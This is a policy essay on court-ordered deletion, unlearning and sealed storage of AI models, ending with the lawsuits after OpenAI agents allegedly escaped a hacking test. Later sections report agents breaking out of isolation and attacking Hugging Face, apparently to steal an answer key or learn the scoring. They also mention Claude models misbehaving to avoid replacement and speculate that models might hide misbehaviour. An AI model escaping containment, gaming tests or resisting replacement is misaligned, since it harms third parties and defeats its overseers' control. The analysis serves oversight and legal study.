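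Nobody has good figures for what share of hidden copies an audit would find. A regulator could get a rough estimate by having someone place harmless dummy models around the company's systems and counting how many the auditors find. The estimate would apply much better to forgotten copies than to copies an employee had deliberately taken home.

### Logs, insiders and penalties

Access logs record who opened the weights and where the files went, so auditors can use them to decide where to look for copies. Copying a terabyte across a network leaves a noticeable trace. The logs are less useful against an administrator who can edit them or someone who can connect a drive directly to the server. Auditors should therefore ask for the cloud provider's records as well as the company's.

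Employees may know about copies that don't appear in any log. A company can do little with a large model unless engineers run it, and any of them could report a retained copy. The Everalbum order helped a little by allowing interviews with willing employees and by requiring the company, for ten years, to give its managers a copy of the order and get signed receipts. But the engineers who handle the weights are not always managers. An order should also go to these engineers and tell them how to contact the regulator directly.

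The penalties for disobeying a deletion order may be too small to deter a company with an expensive model. When the FTC announced the Everalbum settlement, it put the maximum civil penalty at $43,280 for each violation of a final order. The FTC Act counts each day of a continuing failure to obey as a separate violation, so keeping a hidden copy could cost a company about $15.8 million a year. Training GPT-4 cost an estimated $78 million, and a company that hid a copy of its model would pay the penalty only if someone found it.

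Perjury is a stronger threat because the person who signs the statement can go to prison. But a false statement is perjury only if the signer knows it is false. A chief executive who has never asked about backups can honestly swear that, to the best of their knowledge, the model is gone. That is the reason to make the engineer who led the search sign too, and to make both describe what they did.

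### Fingerprint tests on later models

If a company secretly keeps a model and uses it, its later products may contain traces of that model. Fingerprint tests compare two models' behaviour to find out whether one was derived from the other. *Stemma* (2026) looks for fine-grained patterns in a model's choices that fine-tuned, merged, compressed or distilled versions often inherit. The test needs only the model's answers, so an investigator could test a product from outside the company.

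*TokenPrint* (2026) asks each model the same 250 factual questions and compares the sets of tokens the models favour in their answers. It measures the overlap between two sets by dividing the number of tokens they share by the number of distinct tokens across both. If each set has ten tokens and they share eight, the overlap is 8 ÷ 12, or 0.67. For models distilled from DeepSeek's R1, the method narrowed the likely source to a small group of related models but could not reliably identify the exact parent.

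After a deletion, a company that lawfully retrains a model will often reuse its code and most of its data, so the new model may closely resemble the old one. A test that identifies only a model's family could not distinguish this company from one that had kept a copy of the old model.

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes a better way to distinguish a model derived from the original from one the company has retrained. Language models memorize recent training examples more strongly than earlier ones, which leaves a faint trace of the training sequence in the model. Because developers shuffle the data at random, a derived model should show the same trace as the original, while one retrained in a new random sequence should not. But the test requires a record of the original sequence and enough of the training examples to check what the model has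 memorized, and a deletion order may require the company to destroy both.

Distillation is harder to detect when the company hides part of the original model's output. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) identified the correct source, out of ten candidates, for all seven real distilled models it tested. All seven came from R1, which shows its reasoning step by step. When the researchers used only the final answers, accuracy fell to zero. Some commercial models show users only a summary of their reasoning, so outside investigators might face the same difficulty. A regulator could order the company to supply the full reasoning before deleting the model.

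Developers can also prepare for detection by subtly adjusting a model's word choices so that any model trained on its outputs picks up a detectable pattern (Xu and Robey, 2026, *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*). The method was designed to help companies catch competitors who copy them. A regulator could use it only if the company had added the pattern before anyone generated the training data.

Most of these tests compare the suspected copy with the original model, so the regulator should collect evidence before the original is deleted. During the freeze, it could ask the model several hundred questions and keep the answers, which are far too few to rebuild the model from. If the suspected copy is open-weight, the regulator could also use the method in *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025), which requires the copy's weights but not the original's.

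Any result will be probabilistic. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method for listing a model's likely ancestors, designed to include all the true ones at a chosen level of confidence. If the deleted model is not on a list made at 95% confidence, that is good evidence in the company's favour. If it is on the list, the regulator has grounds to demand training records and question the engineers. The Everalbum order allowed FTC staff to pose as customers, so they could have run such tests on the company's products without warning it. These tests cannot detect an unused copy stored on a drive, because they rely on a model's answers.

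## Retraining or unlearning instead of deleting

Deleting a large model also destroys what it learned from lawful data. To avoid this, a court or regulator can instead order the company to remove the effect of the unlawful data. The company could retrain the model without that data, or use machine unlearning to alter the existing weights. If it planned for removal before training, it may only have to rebuild the part of the model that learned from that data. It may also ask to keep the model unchanged and filter its outputs.

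Achille and colleagues, who work at Amazon, classify most of these methods by what they guarantee. A deterministic guarantee means the data certainly had no influence on the remaining model, while a probabilistic one means only that any influence is close to zero. Some methods work on a finished model, while others work only if the company built them into training. The table follows their account and adds output filters.

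| Method | What the company must have done in advance | What it guarantees | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | Kept the lawful data | The removed data has no influence | Cost of a whole training run |
| Training in separable parts | Trained sub-models on separate data | The removed data has no influence | Often a less accurate model |
| Differential privacy | Added noise during training | Any small piece of data has a negligible influence | Lower quality, and a weak guarantee for large groups of data |
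| Approximate unlearning | Nothing | At best, a small and measurable remaining influence | Usually no proof for large models |
| Output filter | Nothing | Nothing about the weights | Misses some outputs and blocks harmless ones |

### Retraining from scratch

If a model is retrained from scratch without the unlawful data, that data cannot affect its weights. No other method gives a stronger guarantee, and researchers judge other methods by how closely the models they produce match a retrained one.

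Retraining means paying for a second training run, but this costs much less if the developer added the unlawful data late in training. For example, if CoCounsel's developers had illegally collected the legal questions they used for fine-tuning, they would only have to repeat the fine-tuning.

The guarantee covers only the data that the company finds and removes. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that developers rarely organise training data by where it came from. If a woman asks for her photographs to be removed, the company has to decide whether to include family pictures, or strangers' pictures with her in the background. A court can reduce this problem by defining the data using something the company can search for, such as a user account or a source website.

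A company might want to replace the unlawful data with synthetic data. Achille and colleagues describe training a generator on the original data, using it to produce a substitute dataset that differs from the original as much as possible, and training the final model on the substitute. In their test on pictures of flowers, a classifier trained this way was right 52% of the time, compared with 96% for one trained on the original pictures. Even if the quality improves, a court should be wary of this method, because the substitute passes on much of what the generator learned from the unlawful data.

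### Training in separable parts

*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) proposed a way to reduce the computation needed for retraining. The company randomly splits its training data into shards and trains a separate sub-model on each, with no exchange of information between them. The system then combines the sub-models' outputs by voting or averaging. To remove a record, the company retrains only the sub-model whose shard contained it.

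With 20 equal shards, removing one record means retraining one sub-model, which is 5% of the work. The company can reduce this a little further by training each sub-model on its shard in slices and saving a checkpoint before each slice, so that it can restart just before the slice that contains the record. On average, this avoids at most a third of the retraining, which lowers the 5% to about 3.3% at best.

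The saving shrinks quickly if the unlawful records are scattered at random. Each record has a 95% chance of missing any given shard, so the chance that K records all miss it is 0.95 multiplied by itself K times. The average number of sub-models to retrain is therefore:

20 × (1 − 0.95^K)

| Scattered records to remove | Sub-models to retrain, on average | Share of the full work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% |
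| 20 | 12.8 | 64% |
| 60 | 19.1 | 95% |
| 100 | 19.9 | 99% |

Having to delete a hundred scattered records removes the benefit of sharding, even if the company trained on a billion records. Bourtoule and colleagues likewise found that sharding stops helping at about three requests per shard. Their method suits occasional requests from individual users, but deletion orders tend to cover thousands or millions of records.

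Sharding can still work for large orders if the company groups its data by source. Achille and colleagues note that the company could then drop a whole shard with almost no work. If Everalbum had trained one sub-model on its users' photos and others on public datasets, it could have deleted the first and kept the rest. But a sub-model trained on one kind of data tends to be narrow and biased, and combining several such sub-models can make the whole system perform much worse. A company that puts doubtful data in its own shard also creates evidence that it had doubts, which would count against it if a court had to decide whether it knowingly broke the law.

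Splitting the data also lowers accuracy, because each sub-model learns from less of it. Bourtoule and colleagues tested 20 shards of 50 slices each. On one simple task, the system handled 8 removal requests 4.6 times as fast as full retraining, and on another it handled 18 requests 2.5 times as fast. It lost less than two percentage points of accuracy on these tasks. On ImageNet, a much harder image recognition task, it handled 39 requests only 1.36 times as fast, and the correct label was among its five best guesses 19 percentage points less often. The loss was under one point when the researchers started from a model already trained on other images and split only the data for the later training into ten shards, but only that later data is then easy to remove.

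A company cannot apply sharding to a model it has already trained in the usual way, so the method does not help with today's large models. A court could require sharding for future models, but the company would have to accept lower quality in every model to prepare for an order it may never receive.

*Unlearning at Scale* describes a different kind of preparation, in which the company logs the order of the data, the random seeds and the other settings for each step of training. To remove some records, it goes back to the last checkpoint before the model first processed any of them. It then repeats the training exactly as before, but with blanks in place of those records. In one test, on a model with 2.8 billion weights, a replay without a random 5% of the records produced exactly the same weights as a separately run control.

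An auditor with the logs could repeat the computation and get the same file, which is better evidence than a sworn statement. But the tests used a single processor and covered only an added stage of training, while large training runs use thousands of processors whose timing can change the result. Scattered records are a problem here too. If each record appears once, removing one at random means repeating half the run on average, and removing 20 at random means repeating about 95%.

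### The formal standard for unlearning

The word "unlearning" now covers several things, including training a model to refuse certain questions. In *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue that the term should be reserved for methods that aim to make a model match one retrained with a precisely specified set of data left out. This is also the most useful meaning for a court, because it gives the court something to compare the altered model with.

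Training involves chance, for example in how the developers shuffle the data, so two training runs on the same data produce slightly different models. The formal standard therefore compares the whole range of models that unlearning could produce with the whole range that retraining could produce. Exact unlearning requires every possible result to be equally likely under both. Approximate unlearning allows a small difference, which researchers often measure with two numbers, ε (epsilon) and δ (delta). For any set S of possible models:

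Pr[unlearned model is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[retrained model is in S] + δ

The same must hold with the two models swapped. Suppose an investigator's test for traces of the removed data wrongly flags 5% of properly retrained models. If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, the test can flag at most 5% × 1.105, or about 5.5%, of the unlearned models. The investigator can hardly tell unlearned models from retrained ones, so for practical purposes the data is gone. If ε is 50, the multiplier is about 5 followed by 21 zeros, and the formula would allow the test to flag every unlearned model.

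*Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) reports attacks on a range of unlearning methods, used to find lower bounds on ε. The attacks established only very small bounds for methods with a mathematical proof, but often showed that ε was above 50 or 60 for methods without one.

Almost no proof of unlearning applies to a large language model. Most require the training error to be convex, or shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. Removing some data then moves that point by an amount that mathematicians can bound. The error of a large neural network has many low points, and each training step depends on all the steps before it, so a small change in the data can lead training to a different low point. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems in that field, concludes that the accuracy and certifiability of most unlearning methods "remain poorly understood".

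Differential privacy avoids this difficulty because the company adds noise during the original training, which limits the influence of every record. But the guarantee weakens when it has to cover many records together. If ε is 0.1 for one record, it can be as high as 10 for 100 records, which raises the multiplier, e^ε, from about 1.1 to 22,000. The method is therefore much better at protecting one person's letter than at removing the effect of a pirated library.

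An inspector also can't settle the question by looking at the weights. Bourtoule and colleagues explain that different data can produce the same weights, and that training on the same data can produce different weights each time. Even with full retraining, the evidence has to come from the procedure, meaning the data list, the code and the logs.

### Removing data and suppressing outputs

Bogen and colleagues argue that people expect unlearning to achieve two separate aims. One is removal, where certain data no longer influences the weights, and the other is suppression, where the model no longer produces certain content. A company can achieve either one without the other.

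Removing material from a model's training data does not always stop the model from producing similar material. CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on images with Creative Commons licences, had no unlicensed Disney pictures in its training data. It can still draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse because it learned from people's own photographs of the character. Similarly, a model retrained without a particular phone number may still produce it by chance, since it has learned what phone numbers look like. Users can also supply the missing information in their requests.

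The opposite case, suppression without removal, is more common. Most unlearning methods for language models train the model further to make certain answers less likely. Some reverse the usual training on the unwanted text, so that the model gets worse at predicting it. Others disrupt the model's internal processing when the topic comes up, or train it to say it doesn't know. These methods can all damage the model's knowledge of related topics, and they don't guarantee that the unwanted data no longer influences the model.

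An output filter is a separate program that checks each answer and blocks the ones that contain forbidden material, without changing the model. It works well for exact copies of a known text, but Bogen and colleagues doubt that any filter can reliably apply copyright's test of "substantial similarity", which even judges find hard. A filter that blocks every picture resembling Spider-Man will also block lawful parodies. The company also has to keep some knowledge of the forbidden material to recognise it. Like other limits on use, a filter works only while the company controls access to the model.

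Whether suppression is enough depends on what the law forbids. In 2019 the EU's highest court let Google comply with a person's right to be forgotten by hiding links from search results in Europe, without deleting the underlying data. A chatbot filter similarly hides information without removing it from the model. But if the Munich court was right that a model with memorised lyrics contains copies of them, a filter would keep the lyrics from users but leave the copies in place.

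Suppression also removes little of what a company gained from the data. Yoon and colleagues imagine a developer that trains a model, without permission, on step-by-step mathematical solutions written by another company's model. The developer is told to unlearn the solutions, so it makes its model fail on the problems they covered. The model still solves other problems better than it would have without the solutions. By the retraining standard, it should lose this improvement too, unless the remaining data would have produced it anyway. A regulator that wants the company to give up its gain should therefore test the model on new problems.

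Companies also have trouble showing that unlearning worked. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, judged eleven methods by how well they removed the chosen data from the model, preserved everything else, kept outsiders from telling which data had been unlearned, and provided the company with evidence that the change had happened. None passed on all four criteria. The last two conflict, because any clear sign that a person's data was removed may also reveal that it was once there.

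Tiwary and colleagues improved the scores by adding a second program on top of the unlearned model. The program has the original model draft each answer and throws out drafts that seem to depend on the removed data. This may be a good product, but a court that ordered removal should not accept it, because the company would still be running the original model.

### Whether the knowledge comes back

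A model that has lost some knowledge can give the same answers as one that still has the knowledge but doesn't show it in its output. To tell them apart, researchers train the model a little further and check whether the knowledge returns.

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, tested six common unlearning methods on Yi-6B, a small language model, with research abstracts and computer code as the material to forget. One method cut the model's accuracy on that material from 78.9% to between 66% and 71%, depending on how strongly they applied it. One round of training on the same material brought accuracy back to about 77%. After repeated removal requests, up to 100 in a row, some models also lost their other abilities, in some cases permanently. Xu and colleagues found only one case in which the chosen knowledge seemed to be gone for good and the rest was intact, which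 is the result a court would want.

Because they trained the model further on the forgotten material itself, some of the recovery may simply be new learning. A fair test gives the same extra training to a model that never had the data. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) makes this comparison by removing a tenth of a dataset and then training each model on a small sample of what was removed. Answers stayed hard to extract from the model retrained without the removed data. RMU, a common unlearning method, did badly in its usual form because the answers quickly became easy to extract again. A modified version of another method, NPO, stayed close to the retrained model, so lasting unlearning may be possible, at least on a small scale. In a similar test on Llama 2, a new method in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) resisted recovery better than three older methods but not as well as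 retraining.

The most worrying results come from further training on data that excludes the removed material. In *DurableUn* (2026), three established methods each cut accuracy on the forgotten material to below 4%, but brief training on unrelated public data raised it to 11%, 22% and 44%. The models cannot have learned the answers from that data, so they must have kept them. With the paper's own method, accuracy stayed at zero, but the model's accuracy on the material it was supposed to keep appears to have been only 4.5%, so it may have resisted recovery because it had forgotten nearly everything.

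*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that training on harmless data could bring back removed content, and that having a similar sentence structure to that content mattered more than having a similar topic. A company therefore can't prevent this just by keeping the topic out of later training.

A likely explanation is that unlearning changes a model's answers faster than its internal representations. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) found that answers adapt early in further training, while internal representations drift much more slowly. If the company stops once the answers look right, most of the old structure remains. Recovery can be incomplete, though. In *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026), retaught models stayed below their original level, and the gap was wider when the researchers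 had removed more.

These experiments mostly used small models, and several used invented facts that researchers had added shortly before removing them. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, studied three leading commercial models of the time: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1. Their developers had used safety training and filters to stop the models from reproducing books, but had not tried to remove the books' text from the models. This worked at first, and GPT-4o never repeated more than 26 words in a row from any of 81 copyrighted books. After further training that included none of the test books, the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some of these books, including single passages of more than 460 words.

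The percentages overstate how much a reader would recognise as copying, because they count matches as short as five words and most of the matching text was in short runs. The long passages are much stronger evidence of copying. Further training on machine-written stories had little effect, which suggests that the books were already in the weights and that certain kinds of training made them accessible again.

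GPT-4o and Gemini are closed models, and the researchers trained them through services the developers sell to customers. Suppression can therefore fail even if the weights never leave the company. It is an even weaker safeguard for a model the company is about to publish, because users can then train it however they like.

### What a court could accept as compliance

Bogen and colleagues think judges should expect developers to make reasonable best efforts, and should not impose a heavy fine just because a model still occasionally produces something close to the removed material. Several of them worked at Google or Microsoft, which would benefit from a lenient standard, but they are right on this point, since even a retrained model can produce such output. However, "best efforts" is too vague to enforce unless the judge specifies in the order what the efforts must achieve.

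If the aim is to stop a model from reproducing certain works or private details, a court could accept a filter, further training or both. The order should set out in advance how these safeguards will be tested, including with reworded requests and attempts by independent experts to get around them, and require the company to fix any failures by a deadline. It should also cover any service that lets customers train the model further, since that training may undo the safeguards.

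If the aim is to take away what the company gained from the data, suppression is not enough. The company should retrain the model without the data, drop the shard that contained it, or replay the training from a checkpoint made before it was added. It should also give an auditor the data list, code and logs to check the work, and destroy the old weights, although finding every copy is difficult.

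A court might allow approximate unlearning where full retraining would be out of proportion to the wrong, but it should not accept a drop in test scores as proof of removal. Yoon and colleagues recommend comparing the altered model with one trained without the data. If a full-sized comparison model would cost too much, the company could train a smaller one or use a checkpoint from before the data was added, as long as it explains the substitute's limits. The court should also require tests of whether the model retains skills it learned from the data and whether the removed knowledge returns after harmless further training. A company that fails these tests can still claim to have suppressed the outputs, but not to have removed the data.

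Leading developers replace their models often, so a court could also use unlearning as a temporary measure. It could let the company keep the current model in service, with unlearning and filters to limit the harm, while the company trains the next one without the unlawful data or the old model's outputs. The company would have to destroy the old model by a set date. This would cost far less than an extra training run, because the company was going to train a new model anyway.

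## Deciding whether to delete a dangerous model

A retraining order works when the problem is unlawful training data. It helps much less when a model's abilities are dangerous, because a replacement trained on lawful data will probably have the same abilities. A regulator might therefore want such a model destroyed and not replaced. No regulator or court appears to have ordered this for a large general-purpose model. In 2026, OpenAI's models broke into another company's computers, and several governments and nonprofits had to decide what to ask for in response.

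### Powers under the EU's AI Act

The European Commission has the most explicit power over general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93*, the Commission may "request" that a company comply with its duties under the Act, reduce a serious risk found in an evaluation, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". A company that ignores such a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

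These powers concern the supply of a model. Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*, an unofficial copy of the law, gives the Act's definition of making a model available, which is to supply it commercially for distribution or use on the EU market, for payment or free. A company that stops supplying the model has complied, even if its own engineers go on using it. The Act defines "recall" only for AI systems, as having them returned to the provider, taken out of service or disabled. Applied to a model, a recall could send customers' copies back to the company that made it. National authorities can go further with AI systems, such as a chatbot or a program that screens job applicants. The Act applies the EU's market surveillance regulation (Regulation 2019/1020) to these systems, and that regulation's corrective measures include destroying a product or otherwise making it inoperable.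 It is less clear that this power covers the weights of the general-purpose model underneath, or a model the company has never put on the market.

The Commission could argue that its power to request "mitigation measures" covers destroying a model's weights, because doing so mitigates the risk. A recital (an explanatory passage) reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* introduces the list of enforcement measures with "inter alia" ("among other things"), so the list may not be complete. The company could reply that lawmakers named three ways to take a model off the market and did not mention destruction. The company probably has the better argument, because lawmakers usually authorise something as drastic as destroying property explicitly, as they did in the market surveillance regulation.

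Another obstacle is that the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, which is when a dangerous ability may first appear. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so lawyers could argue about whether it covers a test that was meant to be isolated but did not stay isolated.

Deletion of a general-purpose model is more likely to happen by agreement. Under Article 93, a company whose model poses a systemic risk can offer commitments during talks with the Commission, which can then make them binding. Those commitments could include destroying the model, much as companies accepted deletion clauses in the FTC's consent orders.

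### California's complaint against OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well experimental models could hack, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. AI agents running on these models got out and attacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, for about two and a half days. OpenAI learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face. On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company in state court. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* blames OpenAI for testing dangerous models "in a flawed and exploitable testing environment without proper oversight" and alleges that the company has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

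California's suit against OpenAI seeks an injunction, disgorgement, abatement of a public nuisance, and civil penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, describes the disgorgement claim as a demand for profits from the company's allegedly risky practices. This is disgorgement in the ordinary sense, and OpenAI could pay it and keep every model. Neither account lists model deletion among the remedies.

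The penalties depend heavily on how a judge counts violations. There are two named defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If each of 80 losses of control counted once, they would owe:

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

The complaint also cites roughly 17,600 separate actions in the Hugging Face attack. Counting each one would bring the total to $88 million, and misleading statements to customers could add more. Profits would be harder to calculate because OpenAI was not yet selling the experimental model, though it may have saved money by spending too little on monitoring.

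Abatement is the remedy closest to deletion. A public nuisance is something that endangers or interferes with the public at large, and a judge can order whoever is responsible to end it, which can mean removing a dangerous object. In 2017, a California appeals court largely upheld an order that made paint manufacturers pay to deal with lead paint in older homes. Bonta could argue that a model is like the paint, but his complaint is mostly about how OpenAI tested its models. An order to isolate and monitor the tests would fit that complaint better than an order to destroy a model. Lee's criticism of use-based deletion also supports such an order, since deletion would leave the faulty test environment in place.

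### What the other plaintiffs asked for

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI on September 29. The suit relies on California's computer crime law and on a 2026 state law that stops a developer from arguing in its defence that its AI caused the harm autonomously. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that LASST wants the court to bar OpenAI and its agents from accessing other people's computers without authorisation, and is not seeking damages.

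On November 12, four other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business. LASST's founder is one of their lawyers. According to Hetzscholdt's *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* (2026), the nonprofits want to stop the companies from developing or deploying systems more capable than their best as of that day. They also want to stop AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into more capable AI. No court had ruled on the claims when Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) appeared the next day.

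| Who asked | What they asked for | What would be hard to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Florida, September 28 | A temporary ban on OpenAI developing models without independent oversight | Who is independent, and how much they must see |
| LASST, September 29 | A ban on unauthorised access by OpenAI or its agents | Whether OpenAI acted "knowingly" |
| Four nonprofits, November 12 | A freeze on more capable systems and on AI-directed AI research | Which of two systems is more capable |
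| California, November 16 | Injunction, abatement, disgorgement and penalties | Which changes would end the nuisance |

The word "knowingly" comes from the injunction LASST proposed, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). It could be a problem for LASST if the agents escaped again and OpenAI again found out late. LASST's best answer is that OpenAI had warning, because LASST alleges that the company took a compromised tool offline on July 5, two days before resuming the tests.

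None of these plaintiffs is reported to have asked for a model to be deleted. This is most surprising in the November suit, where Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) says that today's leading systems are "already autonomously breaking the law". The freeze would leave those systems in use and only prevent something worse from replacing them. Deletion would remove an existing model but let the company build a stronger one, so a court that wanted a dangerous ability gone for more than a few months would need to order both. Hetzscholdt thinks the nonprofits' evidence of risk is much stronger than their case for this injunction, and adding deletion would make that case even harder to make.

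### What deletion removes

Deletion removes a model that someone could steal or misuse, which is very useful if the company's security is poor. Deletion also stops the company's own staff and agents from using the model. But the company still has the training data, the code, the computers and the engineers who built it.

In OpenAI's case, deletion would remove even less. A letter that 15 state attorneys general sent the company in August, citing press reports, says two models powered the agent, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI called "even more capable". Destroying the unreleased model would leave GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had also run the test without the classifiers it normally uses to stop its models from attempting high-risk hacking, and it could do the same with its next model.

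The case for deletion is stronger if the company cannot easily rebuild the model. The dangerous skill may have come from data that is hard to replace, such as unpublished laboratory results, and the order could cover that data too. Or the company may be closing, with its engineers about to leave and its weights likely to go to whoever buys its assets. The effect of deletion may also last longer if the danger lies in how the model behaves rather than what it can do, because the company may be able to retrain with different methods and get an equally capable model that behaves better. But it would need to know what caused the bad behaviour, and the old model is some of the best evidence of that.

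### How long the effect lasts

A large training run usually takes weeks or months, so the company could train a similar model within a few months unless the order forbids it. Other developers would build similar models without its help. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best public closed models in early December. For hacking, the research group Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026).

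These gaps are measured from models the public can already use. If an unreleased model is three months ahead of those, open-weight models would match its hacking skills in roughly nine or ten months. This is an estimate for a typical leading model, and the actual time could be shorter or longer. For example, a developer might leave dangerous material out of an open-weight model's training data, which would slow its progress in biology more than in programming.

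Rebuilding a deleted model also gets cheaper over time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train now would cost about $17 million to match in a year and $2.8 million in two. Deletion therefore delays smaller developers longer than large ones, but still not for very long.

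A rough calculation shows what the delay is worth. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that someone steals a certain model, and that open-weight models will match it in six and a half months. After that, a thief would gain little from the theft. Deletion now prevents a harmful theft with a probability of about:

5% × 6.5 ÷ 12 ≈ 2.7%

If the company builds an equally capable model after three months and protects it no better, the figure drops to about 1.3%. That could still matter a great deal if the theft might lead to a mass-casualty attack, but it would rarely justify destroying a model worth billions of dollars if the model mostly makes ordinary fraud easier.

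Courts are also slow. The evaluation group METR reported in November 2026 that the length of the tasks AI models can complete, mostly in software, was doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continued through a two-year lawsuit, new models would complete tasks about 100 times as long as those the disputed model could manage, and a deletion order at the end would destroy an obsolete model. To have much effect on safety, the order would have to come within weeks, as a preliminary injunction or an emergency measure, when investigators know the least about what went wrong.

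### Evidence, research and users

Investigators can learn what a model did during an incident from its logs, but they need its weights to test what it would have done in other circumstances. The 15 attorneys general wrote that the agents attacked Hugging Face to steal an answer key and cheat on the test. METR, which investigated independently, concluded in August that their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. Researchers could check these explanations by running the same models again in a properly sealed copy of the environment, once with an answer key within reach and once with only the scoring rules. They could not do this if the weights had been deleted, and a retrained model might behave differently.

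A model known to have escaped from a test is also useful for safety research. Engineers can check whether a new monitor would have caught the escape, or look inside the network for signals that appear before the model breaks a rule. Researchers can create misbehaving models on purpose, but their findings may not carry over to a model that learned to misbehave in ordinary training.

Users lose a service as soon as a company withdraws a model, whether or not it then deletes the weights. Deletion makes the loss permanent. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT, and many users complained. OpenAI could restore GPT-4o for paying customers within days only because it still had the weights. Withdrawing an experimental model that nobody outside the company uses has very little effect on the public, so the main harm in deleting one is the loss of evidence and research.

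### Duties to preserve evidence

Anyone who can reasonably expect a lawsuit must keep relevant evidence. Destroying it is called spoliation. A judge can penalise spoliation and, if it was deliberate, may tell the jury to presume that the evidence would have been unfavourable to the party that destroyed it.

The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other attorneys general invoked this duty in an August 3 letter to OpenAI. They asked the company to preserve 11 categories of material, including "All materials relating in any way to the 'pre-release model'" involved in the intrusion. The letter does not mention the weights, but that wording is easily broad enough to include them. The letter is not a court order, and the duty would exist without it, but after receiving it OpenAI could hardly claim that it had not expected a lawsuit.

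OpenAI would therefore have taken a serious legal risk by deleting the model in August, even if it had sincerely wanted to make the public safer. The risk has grown since. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena on August 24. On September 2, Rep. Casar's office (2026) complained that OpenAI had not released logs he had requested. Bonta alleges that the company answered his subpoenas with little more than public statements and redacted messages. Investigators who have not seen the logs cannot yet say that they don't need the model.

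A deletion order could help a company that has something to hide. The company might offer one state a quick settlement that includes destroying the model, which would deprive the other states of evidence. A judge asked to approve such a settlement should first find out who else is investigating and give them time to object.

A temporary exception for evidence, like the one in the Everalbum order, works when there is only one lawsuit. OpenAI faces several lawsuits and investigations over the same events, so the exception would last until the final one closed, probably for years. By then deletion would have almost no effect on safety. In the meantime the dangerous model would stay with the company that had lost control of it, unless the order required it to be kept elsewhere.

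The attorneys general also told OpenAI to stop all internal tests that prompt its models to attempt advanced hacking until it showed that it could run them safely. That was a reasonable demand after an escape. But such tests are how anyone would find out whether a model is dangerous enough to delete, so a long ban would leave a court with old evidence. An exception for tests supervised by an outside evaluator would solve most of the problem.

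### Promises to keep retired models

Some developers have chosen to preserve models rather than delete them. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it had publicly released, and of models it used significantly inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It reasoned that some users value particular models, that researchers can learn from old ones, and that models might have interests that matter morally. It also cited tests in which Claude models facing replacement had misbehaved to avoid it.

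A court order would override this promise, because a public commitment gives the company no right it can assert against a regulator. The two may rarely conflict, since the promise might not cover a model that never got past testing. But Anthropic's last reason is relevant to deletion policy more widely. If models learn from their training data that developers destroy those that misbehave in tests, some might become more likely to hide misbehaviour. This is speculative and would be a weak reason to keep a seriously dangerous model, but it does favour a remedy that takes a model out of use without destroying it.

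Keeping every retired model also creates a security risk. The archive grows each year, and although its older models are soon of little use to a thief, the recent ones may be almost as capable as the company's current products. The promise also does not clearly cover what happens if the company fails, when the weights could pass to creditors.

### Sealed storage with an outside custodian

A court could instead have the weights sealed. The company would encrypt one copy, put it on drives with no network connection and hand the drives to an outside custodian. It would then destroy all its other copies, under the same kind of order it would face for deletion. Software customers already use a similar arrangement called escrow, in which a third party holds a supplier's source code in case the supplier goes out of business. In American lawsuits over software, experts often have to inspect code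 on a computer with no network connection.

The custodian should not be able to open the file alone. Cryptographers can split the decryption key into three shares so that any two recover it and one alone reveals nothing about it. The court, the custodian and the company could hold one each. Nobody could run the model alone, and losing one share would not destroy the evidence. If the company might collude with the custodian, its share should go to an independent expert.

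| | Deletion | Sealed storage | The company's own archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the company use the model again? | Only by retraining it | Only if the court agrees | Yes |
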